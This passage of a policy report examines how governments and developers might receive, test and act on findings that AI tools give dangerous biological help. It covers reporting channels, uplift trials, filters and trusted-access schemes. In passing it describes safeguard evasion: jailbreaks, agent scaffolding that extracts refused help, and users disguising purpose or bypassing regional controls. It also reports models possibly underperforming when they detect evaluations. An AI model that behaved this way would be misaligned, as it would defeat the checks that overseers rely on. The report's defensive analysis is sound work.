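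In the plan's biological example, academic researchers test a new design tool before its release and find that it could help someone design dangerous pathogens. If the company does not report this, the researchers can report it directly to the coordinator. The lead agency confirms the result in a Defense Department laboratory. Officials then ask the company to check its customers' identities, work with DNA suppliers on better screening, and explore whether the tool could speed up vaccine design. The example assumes that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

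This example is favourable because the researchers discover the danger while one company still controls the tool. In Case C, the same process could only help defenders prepare.

### The channels that exist

Since 2024, governments and companies have built parts of this system, mainly for the largest developers. The US testing centre CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, comes closest to being a coordinator. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations, including for biosecurity, and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. A large company with a finding therefore has a government contact, but the centre's published list of tasks does not include taking reports from independent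 scientists or forwarding those reports to defenders.

CAISSI is also working on the common language that O'Brien and colleagues asked for. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating uplift. If evaluators follow the guidance, their reports will be easier for a coordinator to compare.

The division of responsibilities is less settled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026 on managing AI incidents, including harm from misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

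Developers have a similar contact in Britain, the AI Security Institute. The British government made exchanging information one of the institute's three main functions, alongside testing models and research. Because it has links with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the institute can reach people who understand biological weapons more directly than most testers can. But the makers of small design tools are unlikely to have an agreement with it.

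Companies can also warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern". According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the last category includes capabilities related to developing biological weapons, and members have shared information under the agreement, such as collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). A warning could be valuable in Case A because rival chatbots may have the same dangerous capability.

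The agreement covers few developers. The Forum's executive director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The firm in Case B and the university in Case C are not members. Companies share information with each other voluntarily, so the agreement does not ensure that any government hears of a finding. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center asked for a broader forum in which government, industry and biosecurity experts would share information about biological AI models.

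A developer can also brief officials informally before anyone is harmed. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a company that tells an agency about a new capability or preliminary results from its internal tests. But the Forum wants clearer legal protections for those who share information, and these would benefit the companies it represents.

### A two-way classified channel

In all these arrangements, information flows mostly from companies to the government or between companies. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that companies lack classified intelligence about who is seeking weapons, while governments know too little about what the models can do and which users are behaving suspiciously.

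In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center and recommends that it start with biology. Companies would report dangerous capabilities and signs of misuse to the centre, and the government would share relevant intelligence in return. The centre would also run classified tests of models and judge which information was too dangerous to release.

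Suppose a company reports that its new model can help with a particular step in making a weapon. An analyst at the centre may know from intelligence that a group abroad is stuck on that step. The company could then tighten its safeguards around that step first, and the government could investigate whether the group had been using the model.

The company's engineers could not see all of this intelligence. Hersman expects only a small core of people, all US citizens, to have security clearances, with one-time briefings for some others. The centre would write sanitised versions, called "tear lines", at a lower classification. Engineers might learn from a tear line which kind of request to block, but not how the government knew. The tear line might also omit detail they needed to build a good safeguard. Hersman accepts that sensitive material can't circulate widely in companies that employ many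 foreigners.

Companies would have a say in running the centre and would not have to hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. A firewall would prevent the government from using what companies shared for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Hersman thinks trust has been low since June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down two models. Other companies might worry that an honest report would give officials a reason to take down their products.

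The fusion centre would serve leading AI companies, while O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator would take reports from almost anyone. A government could use both. The coordinator could receive a university scientist's report and ask the centre to check it against secret intelligence, without giving the scientist a security clearance. If a government could afford only one, the coordinator would be more useful to the makers and users of biological design tools, who now have hardly any way to report a danger.

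### Legal obstacles and proposed remedies

Reporting a danger in good faith can break export law. The United States restricts the transfer of technology that could help someone make weapons, and it treats release to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export". Hersman warns that a laboratory could face civil penalties or criminal liability for passing on controlled findings, which makes silence safer for the laboratory. A report from one American to another on US soil would not ordinarily be an export, but the rules could apply if an evaluator employs a Canadian biologist or a developer has safety staff in London. Hersman wants a formal body with clear rules on who may receive such information, and says Congress may also have to change the law. Until then, a finder can lower the legal risk by describing the danger in general terms and leaving out the designs.

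O'Brien and colleagues point out that a tester might also commit a crime by making an illegal substance to prove that an AI tool had designed it correctly. In biology, such a test would be dangerous as well. A private finder should therefore be able to report computational evidence and leave any laboratory work to an authorised government facility.

Antitrust law makes companies nervous about sharing information with rivals. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission eased a similar worry in 2014 by stating that sharing cyber threat information would not normally raise antitrust problems. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a limited safe harbour for AI safety information, but warn that the comparison with cyber threats is imperfect, because news of a dangerous capability may also reveal to competitors how good a company's product is. Hersman proposes that companies send anonymised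 data to the fusion centre, which would combine it, so that they need not exchange it directly.

Companies also fear that a report will expose their trade secrets. O'Brien and colleagues propose that officials avoid collecting details of how a company achieved a capability, and that they rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records.

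That exemption fits a company's report better than a scientist's. A published tool's capabilities are not a trade secret, but a report describing them could still help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues mention stricter protections that the government already uses for information about critical infrastructure. It would be simpler for Congress to explicitly exempt reports of dangerous AI capabilities, as the three states have done for their incident reports.

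Liability is a harder problem, because a report is evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If someone later used the tool in an attack, victims could cite the report in court. Both proposals use the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model. It protected companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats if they followed its rules. Hersman would offer a similar safe harbour to AI companies that take part in good faith.

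Individuals need a different kind of protection. In June 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found no whistleblower protection for AI company employees or contracted evaluators, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. California and Illinois have since protected some employees, but not outside evaluators. The 2024 proposal would bar retaliation by "employers or contracting parties", which would cover the evaluator in Case A. It would also send whistleblowers' reports to officials who understand AI, because ordinary government hotlines may have nobody who does. Even so, a law can more easily stop a company from suing an evaluator than make it hire that evaluator again.

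A developer cannot fire independent scientists, but it may close their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms of use. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to publish a clear procedure for outsiders who want to report dangerous capabilities. The procedure could include a promise not to punish good-faith testing. A legal safe harbour would be more reliable, because the developer could not withdraw it after an embarrassing report.

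### Whether immunity would shield negligent developers

Suppose the company in Case A learns in March that its chatbot gives novices dangerous help. It files a confidential report but keeps selling the chatbot unchanged, and in September somebody uses it in an attack. If neither regulators nor victims can use anything connected with the report, the company has gained immunity just by filing it. The public could not have objected before the attack, because nobody outside the reporting channel knew.

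Both proposals, as written, are open to this objection. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to be able to share test results without risking "regulatory liability", a term that could be read very broadly. Hersman limits her safe harbour to good faith but does not define the term.

The best approach is to protect the act of reporting, but not the conduct the report describes. Victims could not use the report in court, but they could still sue over the decision to keep selling the chatbot and use the company's own test records as proof. Protection could also depend on the company reporting promptly and fixing the problem within an agreed time. O'Brien and colleagues would add penalties for failing to report or reporting inaccurately, and a way for officials to verify reports.

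The firewall also needs limits. If officials learned that a tool was dangerous and could not restrict it, the report would be of little use. Hersman's word "punitive" seems to allow a restriction meant to protect the public, though a company that loses its main product for several weeks may still consider that punishment. Read literally, the firewall would also stop the police from acting on a report about a customer who was planning an attack. Hersman can't intend that, since she wants the government to respond rapidly to misuse. The law should make clear that the firewall protects only those who report.

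Someone independent also has to oversee the reporting channel. Letting companies help run the fusion centre may win their trust, but it also gives them influence over a body that judges their products. O'Brien and colleagues insist that the coordinator be impartial. An inspector with access to the reports could publish how many arrived and how long developers took to act, without revealing any biological details. The objection is a good reason to reject blanket immunity, but it is much weaker against a narrow protection with these conditions.

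### The route in Case B

Suppose the scientist and the twenty-person firm in Case B are in the same European country. At present, the scientist's email may reach no one outside the firm. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the firm doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The scientist could try the health ministry or the security service, but might not reach anyone who understood the problem. O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States and left other countries to later research.

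If the country had a coordinator of the same kind, the finding could travel like this:

1. The scientist writes to both the firm and the coordinator, naming the tool and the general type of danger but attaching no designs.
2. The coordinator provides a secure way to send the evidence and asks the firm to suspend the function for a few days.
3. The coordinator's staff mark the report as urgent and pass it to a government laboratory with the expertise that the firm lacks.
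4. If the laboratory confirms the danger, officials ask the firm to search its records for other customers who made similar requests. They tell DNA suppliers only what they need to improve their screening.
5. The coordinator tells the scientist what has happened and agrees a date to review whether the finding can be published.

If the scientist were in the United States, sending designs to a European firm could itself be an illegal export, which would be another reason to keep them out of the first email. A safe harbour for good-faith testing would help if the firm closed the scientist's account or threatened to sue. A whistleblower law that covered only employees would not, because the scientist is a customer.

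A promise not to punish the firm does little to encourage cooperation if a long suspension would drive away its customers. The coordinator could limit that loss by suspending only the dangerous function and having the laboratory check the finding quickly.

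## Checking whether the danger is real

If the scientist's evidence in Case B reaches a government laboratory, its staff have to determine whether the tool can produce dangerous designs and whether a customer could use them. The scientist may have misread the output, the designs may not work when made, or a textbook may offer the same help. No single test covers all of this, and the quickest tests are the least conclusive. A government that acts on weak evidence risks a dispute like the one that followed the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

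### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers. Of the checks on a chatbot like the one in Case A, it takes the least work, because a computer can run and score most of it. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score around 52% on it, against about 22% for human experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

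SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks into a single score, covering skills from solving problems at the laboratory bench to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly across successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards make them refuse risky questions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or only that it refused to answer. To tell the difference, a government needs a version without safeguards, like those that developers often supply to the US government's testing centre.

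Benchmarks measure how well a model answers test questions and how quickly models are improving, but not whether a person could get the same information from the model and use it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

### Expert red-teaming

When expert red-teamers get dangerous help from a tool, officials have its output to examine, such as a plan that other specialists can check step by step. Their success proves that the tool can give such help to someone who asks skilfully, but not that a novice would get it or that the plan would work. A failed attempt proves less, because another team might succeed.

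The best-known early exercise, a study RAND published in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans. An OpenAI study from the same period reached a similar result, although experts using GPT-4 scored slightly higher on all five measures. Pannu and colleagues warned in 2024 that two small studies of models from mid-2023 could not predict what later models would do. They also thought "bioweapons planning" was too vague to test and wanted evaluators to focus on capabilities that could lead to a pandemic or comparable harm.

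Red teams now also have to test the chatbot as an agent. Chan and colleagues report that the software connecting a model to other tools can lead it to give help it would refuse if asked directly. A red team that only types questions into a chat window could miss that danger.

Tests can also mislead because models increasingly recognise them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that a model may perform worse when it detects an uplift trial, and that this could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use, but a poor result is no longer enough to rule out the danger.

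### Trials with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give only one group the AI tool and compare their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used this method for computer-based biology tasks. Novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the answers right, while those who also had AI models got over 17%, a little over three times the accuracy. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds rather than accuracy rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without AI models and 27.7% with them, which is above the expert baseline.

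Other trials ask people to write a plan for laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of this kind. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, using either Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, or an early version of Beam. They did not know which model they had. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for a decision about release because it shows what Beam adds to what people can already get. But the trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

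The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

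Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI helps people carry one out. Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller or shorter. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for instance, staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, but there were too few of them to show whether AI helped.

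Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

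Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner, though chance could explain the gap in success rates. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

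This result does not prove that AI doesn't help. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped pay for the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

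A government that received a finding this week could not wait for an eight-week trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that such studies don't fit companies' release schedules and recommends running one about every six months. It identifies a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost, as the main obstacle. Regular trials would help officials interpret quick tests. If they knew how much one model had helped novices in a laboratory, they could better judge a new model with a similar benchmark score. GovAI also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which are harder to design. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, so their results reveal little about whether a model would help a trained biologist work faster.

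### Tests of design tools

Testers can give the tools in Cases B and C problems that laboratories have already solved, using results that were not in the training data, and compare the tools' predictions with those results. A virology quiz wouldn't work because these tools don't answer questions in ordinary language. The comparison shows how accurately a tool predicts a particular biological property, but not whether it would be equally accurate for a dangerous pathogen if its training data included little about one.

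An open-weight tool needs another test, because users can change it. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effects did not necessarily last after further training. Testers who examined only the published version in Case C could therefore wrongly clear it. They should also train a copy further and test that, doing both on secure computers.

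A second AISI study, published the same day, examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from limited published information. If they can, restricting the original achieves less, and officials assessing a hosted tool need to know how much its makers have already published.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now run some design work on their own, so testers should try a design tool both with and without an agent. Some general-purpose models also need their own design tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a company assessment in which Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants at designing biological sequences.

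### Why testers do not make the pathogen

A laboratory could test the danger in Case B by making one of the designs, but if the design worked, the laboratory would be holding a new pathogen for which there might be no vaccine or treatment. An accident could then start the outbreak that the test was meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues warn of this risk where researchers check an AI model's predictions by running many experiments on live, infectious pathogens. A successful test would also create an information hazard, because anyone who learned the result would know that the tool's designs were worth making.

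The test could also be illegal. A private scientist might breach the rules on listed pathogens or the US policy of July 2026 on high-risk research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from making biological weapons but allows work with a genuine protective purpose. If a government secretly made new pathogens for testing, though, other states would find it hard to distinguish that from a weapons programme.

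Testers use harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues chose a virus that cannot cause an epidemic, and the outside firm that tested GPT-6.2 Astra also used substitutes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes another example, in which a laboratory ran an AI-written script for assembling DNA. All three runs succeeded, and sequencing confirmed the product. SecureBio cautions that the test covered only a narrow part of what an attacker would need and did not show that AI had made bioweapons easier to develop.

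Success with any proxy may not carry over to the real task. A dangerous virus may be harder to make than a harmless one, or the tool may have less information about it. Officials should therefore ask exactly which part of the dangerous task a proxy represents, and treat success as evidence about that part alone.

### Do benchmarks overstate the danger?

One sceptical reader of SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, where the work is messy and physical. Hong and colleagues found solid support for this doubt. Models that beat experts on benchmarks did not clearly help novices complete the work. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core tasks, while forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and participants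 in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In its December 2025 report, AISI found that models still struggled to design a plasmid (a small loop of DNA) from start to finish, and it cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The main objection to the laboratory evidence is that it is out of date. The 2025 trial used models that are now well over a year out of date, and most participants had only four hours' training in using them. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports a participant's complaint that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created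 in 2022. Benchmarks can also understate danger, because models score lower when they refuse to answer or detect that they are being tested.

Sceptics rightly argue that a benchmark score alone is a poor reason to take a tool away from its users for months. But their evidence does much less to justify ignoring a high score, because the best trial so far could easily have missed a substantial effect. A high score should lead to a more realistic test, perhaps with brief restrictions on the tool in the meantime.

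### What one positive test means

Even a fairly good test will often be wrong if real dangers are rare. Suppose that one in ten findings of the kind in Case B concerns a real danger. The government has a test that catches 80% of real dangers but also gives a false alarm for 15% of harmless tools. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any others. Out of 1,000 findings, the results would be:

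| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Danger is not real | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 positive results are correct, so a positive result means about a 37% chance that the danger is real. Most positive results are false, even though the test is right far more often than wrong, because harmless tools outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. Negative results are more reliable, with only 20 of 785 wrong, or about 2.5%, but that is still a high error rate if the missed danger is a pandemic.

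If a second, equally accurate test is also positive, the chance that the danger is real rises from 37% to about 76%. This holds only if the tests make their mistakes independently. A second benchmark with the same flaw as the first adds little evidence, so a government would do better to follow a benchmark with a laboratory proxy.

False alarms do lasting damage. Natural microbes often triggered BioWatch, a US programme that monitors the air in cities for biological agents. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these false positives undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid responses. Companies might similarly stop cooperating with officials who keep suspending harmless tools.

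### When a temporary restriction is worth its cost

A 37% chance is too low to call the danger proven, but a government can justify a temporary limit without proof. It has to compare the burden on users, which they bear whether or not the danger is real, with the harm the limit would prevent if the danger is real. The limit is worth imposing if that harm would be at least 2.7 times the burden at a 37% chance, or at least ten times the burden at a 10% chance.

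Suppose that suspending the suspect function for four weeks would cost the firm in Case B €1 million in lost research and sales, and closing the whole tool would cost €3 million. Suppose also that, if the danger is real, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would use those four weeks to prepare an attack that would do €100 billion of damage. Either restriction would halve that chance, since some attackers would find another tool. Either would then prevent €5 million of damage on average if the danger is real, and less once officials allow for the possibility that it isn't.

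| Chance that the danger is real | Average harm prevented | Suspend the function for €1 million? | Close the tool for €3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, before any test | €0.5 million | No | No |
| 37%, after one positive test | €1.9 million | Yes | No |
| 76%, after two positive tests | €3.8 million | Yes | Yes |

A pause of a few days before the first test could still make sense, because laboratories can often rearrange their work with almost no disruption. On these numbers, a narrow restriction is also better than a broad one while the evidence is uncertain. In Case C, where people have already downloaded the tool, taking down the original would prevent much less harm, so a positive test would be a weaker reason to do it.

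The chance of an attack is the least certain number in this calculation. If it were 1 in 1,000, closing the whole tool would be worthwhile even before the first test, but at 1 in 100,000 neither restriction would be worthwhile even after two positive results. Testing the tool can't establish this chance, because it depends on who wants to make a weapon and how far they have got.

That is a question for intelligence services. When MI5's head warned about AI and bioweapons on 13 October 2026, he added that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. EconoTimes reports that MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre combines security and technical expertise and draws on AISI and other agencies. In Case B, the centre could tell officials whether a known group was looking for this kind of tool. Without such information, officials have only indirect signs, such as the five misuse cases that Anthropic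 reported in September. Those cases show some interest in dangerous biology, but not how common it is.

### Agreeing thresholds in advance

If officials first discuss these numbers after an alarming test, they will do so under pressure, with a company arguing for delay. They can avoid some of that pressure by deciding beforehand which results would justify which response. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a precedent from disease surveillance. In 2023, he learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for escalating. They compared figures from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years, found nothing unusual and did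 not escalate.

RAND's "if-then" framework of December 2026 applies the same idea to biological design tools. Lee and colleagues identify specific hazardous capabilities, set a risk threshold for each and match it to policy responses that follow if evidence shows a tool has crossed it. The framework also includes preparations for advances that have not happened yet, which matters because some safeguards take longer to build than a tool takes to spread. Participants in expert workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also strongly favoured tying concrete triggers to responses set in advance.

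For the tool in Case B, a hypothetical rule of this kind might require the firm to suspend the function for up to four weeks if one independent test is positive. If a laboratory proxy then confirms the danger, the firm would restore the function only for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and DNA suppliers would update their screening. If the proxy is negative, the suspension would end. The firm would know from the start what restrictions each result would bring, and officials would not have to improvise a response.

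Panjabi proposes three triggers that apply to AI more broadly:

- **Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement.** He pairs this with independent red-teaming before models are released.
- **Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory.** This calls for watermarks and other ways to trace designs back to the tool that made them.
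- **AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.** The response is wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and of the machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

These triggers are good choices because each marks a point where an AI tool's help starts to become practical ability in a laboratory. But several of the responses have to be in place before the trigger occurs, or nobody will notice it. For example, a DNA supplier can't recognise a sequence as AI-generated unless the design tool has already marked it or left some other trace.

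Without agreed thresholds, even well-informed people can disagree about whether AI has crossed one. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. A month earlier, a RAND report's lead author had said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Panjabi thinks Gates is right about weapon design, but points out that nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance what should happen when that threshold was crossed.

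## Restricting who can use a tool its developer still controls

If tests confirm that a hosted tool is dangerous, its developer can restrict it in several ways. From mildest to strongest, the developer can make the tool refuse or filter dangerous requests, keep records of what users do, check who they are, approve them by institution and purpose, release the tool to defenders before anyone else, remove one function, or suspend the whole tool. The milder measures leave most users unaffected, but they work only if the developer can recognise a dangerous request or a dangerous person. Suspending the tool doesn't require that ability, but every user loses access.

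### Refusals and filters

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline dangerous requests. A filter is a separate, smaller AI model that reads both requests and answers, and intervenes when it detects a forbidden subject. Both work best against novices who ask openly for something obviously dangerous.

A filter meant to stop dangerous biology requests can also block many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests indicated that its model Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, so it launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology queries to Opus 5, a less capable model. These included questions about users' symptoms and basic biology. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic didn't say how many dangerous requests the new filter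 misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model less secure.

The new filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because harmless and harmful projects can look the same. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a filter strict enough to stop a poisoner might have blocked their work too. Filters can also miss a harmful request when the user disguises its purpose.

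Biological design tools are even harder to filter. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that content filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. A filter may pass a dangerous design because the design resembles no known threat.

### Records of use

A user's requests over a month may show what they are trying to do, even though a single request often reveals little. A developer that keeps records can notice such patterns and, after a dangerous function is found, search for anyone who has already used it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, reports that even a simple count of each user's queries can reveal unusual use.

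Records mostly help after misuse has occurred, and they worry customers with secrets, such as drug companies with unpatented molecules. Some business customers therefore have agreements that the developer will keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company's Mythos models, which have fewer restrictions on biology, require 30 days of data retention by default. That is short compared with a year-long research project.

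Anthropic is introducing an alternative in which customers store the data on their own cloud systems and automated monitoring runs there. By default, the customer also carries out any human review. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but if the customer is misusing the tool, its own staff will review the alarms.

### Why filters need identity checks

Suppose people send a chatbot a million biology queries, ten of them malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and favorable to the filter. A research filter described in *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) had a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, and a stricter setting was harder to evade but produced more false alarms.

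The filter has about a 90% chance of catching all ten malicious queries, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 500 is genuine. Blocking every flagged query would be a small nuisance to someone with a single question, but it could make the chatbot useless to a virologist whose ordinary work keeps setting off the filter. It would also leave the malicious users free to try again. The company would have to investigate before banning or reporting anyone, which would take its staff more than 800 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

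Identity checks help because they add information that isn't in the query. Suppose 4,500 of the false alarms come from scientists the company has verified. It can give these scientists looser filters and keep records of their work. Its staff then have about 510 alarms to review, which takes about 85 hours, and roughly 1 in 50 is genuine. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned person can't return simply by opening another account.

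This calculation assumes that no malicious query comes from a verified scientist. If one does, the looser filter for verified users makes the attack easier, so those users still need some monitoring.

Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of checks modelled on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Such checks burden everyone who has to prove their identity, including people with good reasons for privacy. One expert interviewed by Carter and Butchello said some scientists may fear that their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. The checks fail when a user borrows an identity or buys access through somebody else's account.

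### Five cases of working scientists

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes it was the first private firm to publish evidence of this kind. In all five cases, users had bypassed controls meant to block people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

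Three cases concerned viruses. In the first, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. The request led investigators to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. Filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help. In the third, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The project concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, but the filter did not block the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

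The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended.

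Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to shut down the networks the platform relied on. The platform's operator returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. A ban by one company therefore achieves much less if its competitors don't act too.

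The company did not allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their identities partly because naming them could expose them to harm. It also did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat assisted by Claude, but it did conclude that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

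Anthropic argues that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so it can't prevent harm while allowing beneficial use. It concludes that developers must use information about accounts and institutions to verify users, keep enough data to detect misuse, and offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it runs such a programme, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. However, the toxin cases do support its argument about filters.

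The five cases also show that checking identity is not enough. These people were real scientists, some backed by credible institutions, and an identity check alone would probably have cleared them. A reviewer would have needed to know where they planned to do the work, who was paying for it and what it was for.

### Trusted access for biologists

Managed access covers those questions. The leading developers call their versions "trusted access". Anthropic, for example, releases the same underlying model under two names with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters redirect professional biology requests to the weaker Opus models. Only vetted users can use Mythos.

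Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September 2026 that the company, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Members can use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, but its other restrictions still apply. At that time only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though the company was working with the government to admit more organisations, including partners abroad. Life scientists can now apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

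OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate model for biology and drug discovery, which the company first offered to qualified business customers in the United States in April, and to eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI vets the organisation, which then manages its own users. This saves OpenAI from checking every scientist at a large drug company, but a careless customer could let in someone OpenAI would have refused.

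Each company decides what counts as a legitimate user, so an applicant rejected by one may be able to get similar help from another. SecureBio wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default. That would close some of these gaps, but officials would also need to find out whether companies' access schemes work. GovAI's proposal that companies assess the biological risks of trusted access would help them do that.

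### The NTI framework for design tools

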